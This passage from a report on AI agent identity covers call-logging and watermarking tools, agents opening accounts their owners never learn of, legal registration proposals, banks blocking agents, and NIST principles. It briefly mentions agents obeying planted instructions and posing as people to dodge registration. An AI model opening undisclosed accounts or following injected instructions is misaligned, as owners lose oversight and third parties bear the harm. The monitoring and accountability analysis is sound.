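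The second tool, Aegis, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, so an agent making 200 calls would lose less than two seconds, which is too little to justify going without records. Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But its records identified only the calling program and its session, not the full chain back to the person who started the work. Aegis also saves each call's full input and output, which would create another copy of any API key they contained unless something removed the key first.

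The third tool hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes so that missing information can be recovered later. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test with every agent's identifier removed, it scored 21.5–24.5%, while other methods scored at most 4.2%. That is far too unreliable for deciding who should pay damages. Even a correct answer would identify only the agent, and somebody would still have to find its owner.

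### Accounts that the owner doesn't know about

An owner who asks for a website may never learn that the agent opened accounts with a web host, a database company and an email service. The agent may mention them in a long summary or not at all. If it passes work to other agents, those agents can open accounts too.

This becomes a serious problem after a theft. Suppose an agent has opened five accounts through its provider, four with its owner's email address and three anonymously, and malware then copies everything on the owner's computer. The provider can withdraw the first five if the services support auth.md's revocation messages. The owner may find the next four by searching their mailbox. The last three may appear only in the agent's files, so wiping the computer to remove the malware could erase the only record of accounts that still need closing.

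Even an owner who remembers an anonymous account may have trouble closing it if its token is stolen. The service has no name or email address to check, so the token may be the only evidence of ownership, and the thief has it too.

The simplest remedy is to have software outside the agent record every registration. A credential vault that collects new tokens could also save each service's name, the date and the instructions for cancelling the token. It should keep a copy of this list off the computer. AIP would go further by letting the owner revoke an agent in a central registry. Services would check the registry directly before sensitive actions. For other actions, they would use a list that the registry updates every 15 minutes. This would work only with services that have adopted the protocol.

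### Accounts with no known owner

A service may have only an IP address and a record of activity for an unclaimed account. The address could belong to a data centre with thousands of customers. The service can close the account, but it can't easily bill anyone or keep the same person from returning. Most agents registered on Moltbook are unclaimed.

Cloudflare's 60-minute limit works well here because it prevents an unclaimed account from sitting unused for months until somebody finds a harmful use for it. But deleting the account doesn't identify who was behind it, so Cloudflare would need to keep some records after deletion to help a victim of a fake login page.

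When an agent registers with a cryptocurrency wallet, as on Abba Baba, the site can tell when the same key returns. That is enough to recognise a regular customer or enforce a ban on that wallet, but a new wallet costs almost nothing to create. If the money came through an exchange that checks its customers' identities, investigators may be able to trace the payments to a person, but Abba Baba's free test coins leave no such trail.

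A service can accept accounts that agents open if it is willing to cover the damage itself, which is reasonable for a free search tool with low limits. Accepting them would be reckless for a service that lets new accounts send thousands of emails, because most of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

### Registering a legal person behind each agent

Some legal scholars propose closing this gap by law. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties an AI's action to a human, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identification tells AI agents apart, so that the law can penalise the right one. Thick identification is difficult because an agent can copy itself, split up its work and disappear.

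One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Each official action would need the company's digital certificate, which the AI in charge could use to give other AIs limited powers. A service could then trace an account to the A-corp and its owners. The owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

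Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's AIs to avoid breaking the law because damages would use up money and computing power that the AIs need for their goals. That depends on the AIs valuing those resources and foreseeing the penalty, and an agent following a planted instruction might do neither. The A-corp might also have no money, in which case a victim who wins in court gets nothing unless the owners are liable too or the law requires insurance.

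Blycha and colleagues propose registering the agents themselves. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), each agent has an entry in a registry that links it to at least one legal person, such as an individual or a company. Machine-readable legal instruments set out the agent's authority, and software checks them before the agent acts. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. AULA is still a proposal, and they list testing it in practice among the open questions.

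Registration reduces privacy. Some people have good reasons to use a service without giving their name, and a registry that recorded every agent's accounts would reveal even more about the agents' owners than Moltbook's public claims do. A registry could give each service a different identifier for the same agent and disclose the owner's name only under a court order, but it would still be an attractive target for thieves.

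The cost depends on what people have to register. Arbel and colleagues imagine an assistant that starts 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. At an illustrative $50 per registration, registering every copy would cost $850, while one A-corp covering all of them would cost $50. Even one fee and some paperwork could put off a student who wants to try an agent for an afternoon.

Enforcement looks like the biggest obstacle to requiring registration for every agent. If services reject unregistered agents, a dishonest owner can have the agent pose as a person, which services already struggle to detect. The owner could also hire somebody on a site like RentAHuman to register instead. The requirement may be unenforceable against owners abroad. It would therefore mostly burden honest users. Limiting it to agents that move large sums or send bulk messages seems more practical, because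 services already have a reason to check those accounts carefully.

### Banks that turned agents away

Several banks decided in October 2026 that knowing who their customers are wasn't enough to let outside AI agents into those customers' accounts. National Law Review reports that JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup don't allow outside agents to log in with a customer's credentials. Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by such agents to move clients' money. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, citing Reuters and Axios, reports that Morgan Stanley has also started blocking outside agents.

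The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who is liable for payments the agents authorise. The bank wants a person to approve any money leaving an account.

Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November allow customers to use agents at their own risk and treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan blocks agents, but from 1 January 2027 it will treat instructions from any agent that gets past the block as the customer's own.

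These terms may not decide every dispute. Federal law limits how much consumers can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers, and a bank can't remove that protection by contract. But if a customer gives somebody else the means to use the account, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The rule was written for people and organisations, so it is unclear how it applies to software. National Law Review advises banks to prepare to act on a customer's notice, for example by recording the agent's name and replacing the customer's credentials.

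The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Agents could move idle cash into accounts that pay more interest, which by one estimate could cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money in the incidents that Reuters and Axios described. The security concern is still reasonable, since a mistaken transfer can be hard to reverse. But blocking agents that only compare interest rates would protect the banks' profits more than their customers.

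Most of these banks still let approved services read balances without moving money. The Paypers reports that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, and that officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who is liable for mistakes. Meta, whose Muse assistant helped prompt the restrictions, is developing a protocol called Poppy that would let companies identify when an agent is acting for a customer.

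### Official work on agent identity

NIST began a project on agent identity in February. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST proposed demonstrating how existing identity methods could work for agents in enterprise settings. A company can give its own agents identities and keep a list of them, but a public website can't do either for an unknown agent that sends it a request.

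More than 600 responses followed, and on 27 October NIST published ten design principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and agents shouldn't be able to alter the record of their actions. The principles cover consumer services as well as enterprises, but NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. It plans to publish a practice guide with working examples. NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments.

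NIST and two US security agencies also published guidance in October on incidents during AI training and testing. The Mitiga co-founder objects in TechRadar that the guidance recommends monitoring the model, the surrounding software, the host computer and the network, but not identities or API tokens. Mitiga sells security services and so has an interest in pointing out such gaps, but this one would matter to a service trying to trace an agent's requests.

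In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government also had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).
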